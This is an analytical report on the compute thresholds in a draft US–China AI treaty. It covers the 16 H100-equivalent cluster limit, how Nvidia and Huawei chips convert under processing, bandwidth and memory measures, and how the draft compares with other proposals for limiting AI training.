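Under the draft, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to find such clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also have to submit a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, and update it at least every 90 days.

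Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models on them. Sixteen H100-equivalents is therefore a threshold for monitoring and doesn't cap a country's total compute. China or the United States could have millions of H100-equivalents as long as inspectors could check how the chips were used.

The draft limits training separately, by the total number of operations in a run.

| Type of training run | Operations | Rule |
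|---|---|---|
| Any | under 10²² | no oversight |
| Any | 10²² to 10²⁴ | advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Any | over 10²⁴ | banned |
| Further training of an existing model | over 10²³ | banned |

DeepSeek-V3's main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit of 10²⁴. The limit on further training is stricter because developers have already released the parameters of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody can take those back. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

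The authors chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

An unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days. A banned run, at 10²⁴ operations, would take two years, which is too long to be practical.

### Why the treaty needs a common unit

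A limit of 16 chips of any kind would be very uneven, because 16 B300s have about 23 times the total processing performance (TPP) of 16 H20s. Negotiators of earlier arms treaties faced the same difficulty and used a common physical measure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, whatever their design, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

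In MIRI's draft, one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824:

H100-equivalents = aggregate TPP of the cluster ÷ 15,824

Adding up capacity in this way also means negotiators don't have to define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues see no clear distinction between AI chips and other advanced processors, so the draft covers any cluster above the limit that someone could set up to train or run AI models.

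The United States can choose any unit for its own export rules. Under the draft treaty, however, the United States and China would form the first Executive Council and either could veto a decision, so both would have to accept the formula for converting their chips into H100-equivalents.

The treaty would also cover chips that US export limits can't reach, such as Huawei's, because inspectors in every member country would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

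### Converting 16 H100s into other chips

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is an aggregate TPP of 16 × 15,824, or about 253,000. For the two chips at the centre of the substitution debate, that gives:

Ascend 910C: 253,000 ÷ 12,480 = 20

H20: 253,000 ÷ 2,368 = 107

The first line uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of the 910C's speed. The slightly lower speed implied by Huawei's own tests gives 21 chips.

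Sixteen H100s have a combined memory bandwidth of 53.6 TB/s, and 13 H20s provide nearly as much. The table shows how many of each chip match 16 H100s on three measures. Specifications not given earlier in the report are commonly cited figures.

| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| H20 | 107 | 13 | 13 |
| Ascend 910C | 20–21 | 17 | 10 |
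| B300 | 5 | 7 | 4–5 |
| V100, 32 GB version | 127 | 60 | 40 |

Like the November rule's threshold, a limit based on TPP favours owners of chips with a lot of fast memory. The owner of 107 H20s would have the calculating speed of 16 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 128 H100s. Owners of 910Cs would gain much less, because 21 of those chips have only about 25% more bandwidth than 16 H100s.

A limit based on memory bandwidth favours chips with high computing power relative to their bandwidth. It would allow nearly seven B300s, with the combined TPP of about 23 H100s, or 13 H20s, with the combined TPP of only two H100s.

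TPP is the better single measure for a treaty that mainly restricts training. At 50% utilisation, 13 H20s would need more than 16 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors enforcing a bandwidth limit would have to check clusters that can barely train a model. Scher and colleagues also say that other specifications, such as high-bandwidth memory, matter less for training than operations per second.

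That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on generating text. A cluster of 107 H20s counts as 16 H100-equivalents, but it could be much more useful for that work than 16 H100s.

### The second test, for memory

The draft's current definition addresses this problem by also requiring monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Thirteen H20s have 1,248 GB, so a fourteenth puts the cluster over the limit. Memory capacity isn't the same as bandwidth, but stacks of high-bandwidth memory provide both, so a limit based on either would allow almost the same number of H20s.

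The memory test favours Nvidia's best chips over Chinese ones. An owner could keep ten 910Cs without monitoring, which together have the TPP of about 7.6 H100s, or four B300s, which together have the TPP of nearly 14. China can't legally import B300s, so its negotiators might object.

Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight. One server of 910Cs would stay under both limits, and two would exceed the memory limit. A single server of B300s would exceed both.

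The systems that train leading models exceed the limit whether it is measured by TPP or by memory. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which the draft gives as an example of a covered cluster, has the TPP of about 290 H100s. That is 18 times the limit, and its memory is 38 times the permitted amount.

The method of converting chips to H100-equivalents would matter a great deal if a later treaty capped each country's total. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk counted in China equal about 220,000 H100s by TPP and 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. China would want the treaty to use TPP, while the United States would want it to use memory bandwidth.

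The unit also leaves open which number format to use. For the H100, H20 and 910C, the 16-bit speed and the TPP give the same number of H100-equivalents. A B300 is 2.3 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed but 3.4 by its TPP, which uses 4-bit arithmetic. The speed limit would therefore allow seven B300s by 16-bit speed but only four by TPP.

TPP can overstate the 910C's performance for a similar reason, since a developer would probably train on it in 16 bits. At 50% utilisation, 21 of them would take about 15 days to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working in 8 bits would take half as long in each case.

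MIRI says the technical body might also limit the bandwidth between monitored chips to make large training runs difficult. This would probably hurt Huawei's systems more than Nvidia's, because a developer with weaker chips has to divide a model among more of them.

### Other ways to set the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set numerical limits: MIRI's draft, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

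| Proposal | Training: oversight above | Training: ban above | Speed: oversight above | Speed: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ a second | 10¹⁹ a second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ a second | 10²⁰ a second |

The training limits are in total operations, and "oversight" means either monitoring or a licence. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the level in the last two proposals. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium on training above the same threshold two years before MIRI's proposal.

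A limit on total training operations applies equally to weak and strong chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations counts the same on H20s, 910Cs or B300s, so a developer gains nothing under the rule by substituting one for another. The limit requires no conversion between chips, and differences in memory don't distort the count.

MIRI's cluster limit is easier for inspectors to check than a limit on the total computation in a training run. An inspector can't see that total by looking at a building, because it depends on how long the chips worked, how well the software used them and which calculations belonged to the run. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the text that earlier models generated for training, tracing each contribution back to the last significant human change. His definition would count the reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation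 for which H20s are well suited, but it would require detailed records from everyone involved.

Limits on operations per second favour chips with fast memory, much as limits on TPP do. At 16-bit precision, reaching 10¹⁸ operations per second takes about 1,010 H100s, 1,330 Ascend 910Cs or 6,760 H20s. This bias matters most for Aguirre's upper limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, which applies to running models.

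Raw operations per second are also more sensitive to the number format than TPP. A B300 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. If a treaty didn't specify the format, its parties could count the same chip at either speed, a sixfold difference. The chip's TPP differs by only a factor of 1.5 between the two formats.

Electric power would be a very different measure. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss it as a way to find data centres and estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. That estimate fits H100s, but weak chips do less calculation for the same power. Using the server and system figures from earlier sections, a 10-megawatt site could run:

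| Chip | Number at 10 MW | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| Ascend 910C | 6,900 | 5,200 |
| H20 | 19,000 | 2,850 |

A power limit would therefore be hardest on owners of weak or old chips, at least for training. The 19,000 H20s would have as much memory bandwidth as about 23,000 H100s, so even a power limit would favour the H20 for some work. A power limit would also loosen over time as chips became more efficient, whereas a limit in H100-equivalents would stay the same.

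### Objections and replies

Any unit based on one specification will undervalue chips that are strong in another. MIRI's memory test covers the H20, but a chip with a small amount of very fast memory could still count for less than it should. The draft lets the technical body propose new definitions, and its director could change the cluster limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. Changes lasting longer than that would need the Executive Council's approval, so the United States or China could block a correction that counted its own chips more heavily.

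A cluster limit is itself a threshold that smaller sites could stay below, so the draft combines it with short-notice inspections, limits on research and rules against splitting clusters.

Small and old chips are so common that an organization could reach the limit for reasons unrelated to AI. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen H100-equivalents could be between 48 and 160 personal computers. A design studio or a university might own that many.

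Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend excluding as much hardware as possible that can't support a large training run, such as personal computers. This saves inspectors a lot of work at little risk, since ordinary computers lack the memory and fast links for efficient training. But someone still has to decide which hardware to exclude. An old V100 has only about an eighth of the TPP of an H100, yet Nvidia built it for data centres and made it easy to connect to others.

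Records of existing chips are incomplete even for newer models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no named owner, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Older chips are likely to be harder to trace because many have changed hands.

Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with the largest sites, declaring clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The second group would include any site with 35 or more CloudMatrix systems. Starting with the largest sites would bring most important hardware under monitoring before anyone had to count old graphics cards, but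 it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

Weak chips would become more important if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To provide the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 H100-equivalents after three years

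By then, one 910C, four H20s or a few good personal computers would exceed the limit as measured by TPP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same objection to training limits in general, arguing that regulators would have to adjust them continually and eventually test what models can do.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but they say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose instead to slow the improvement by restricting research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without it, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers.
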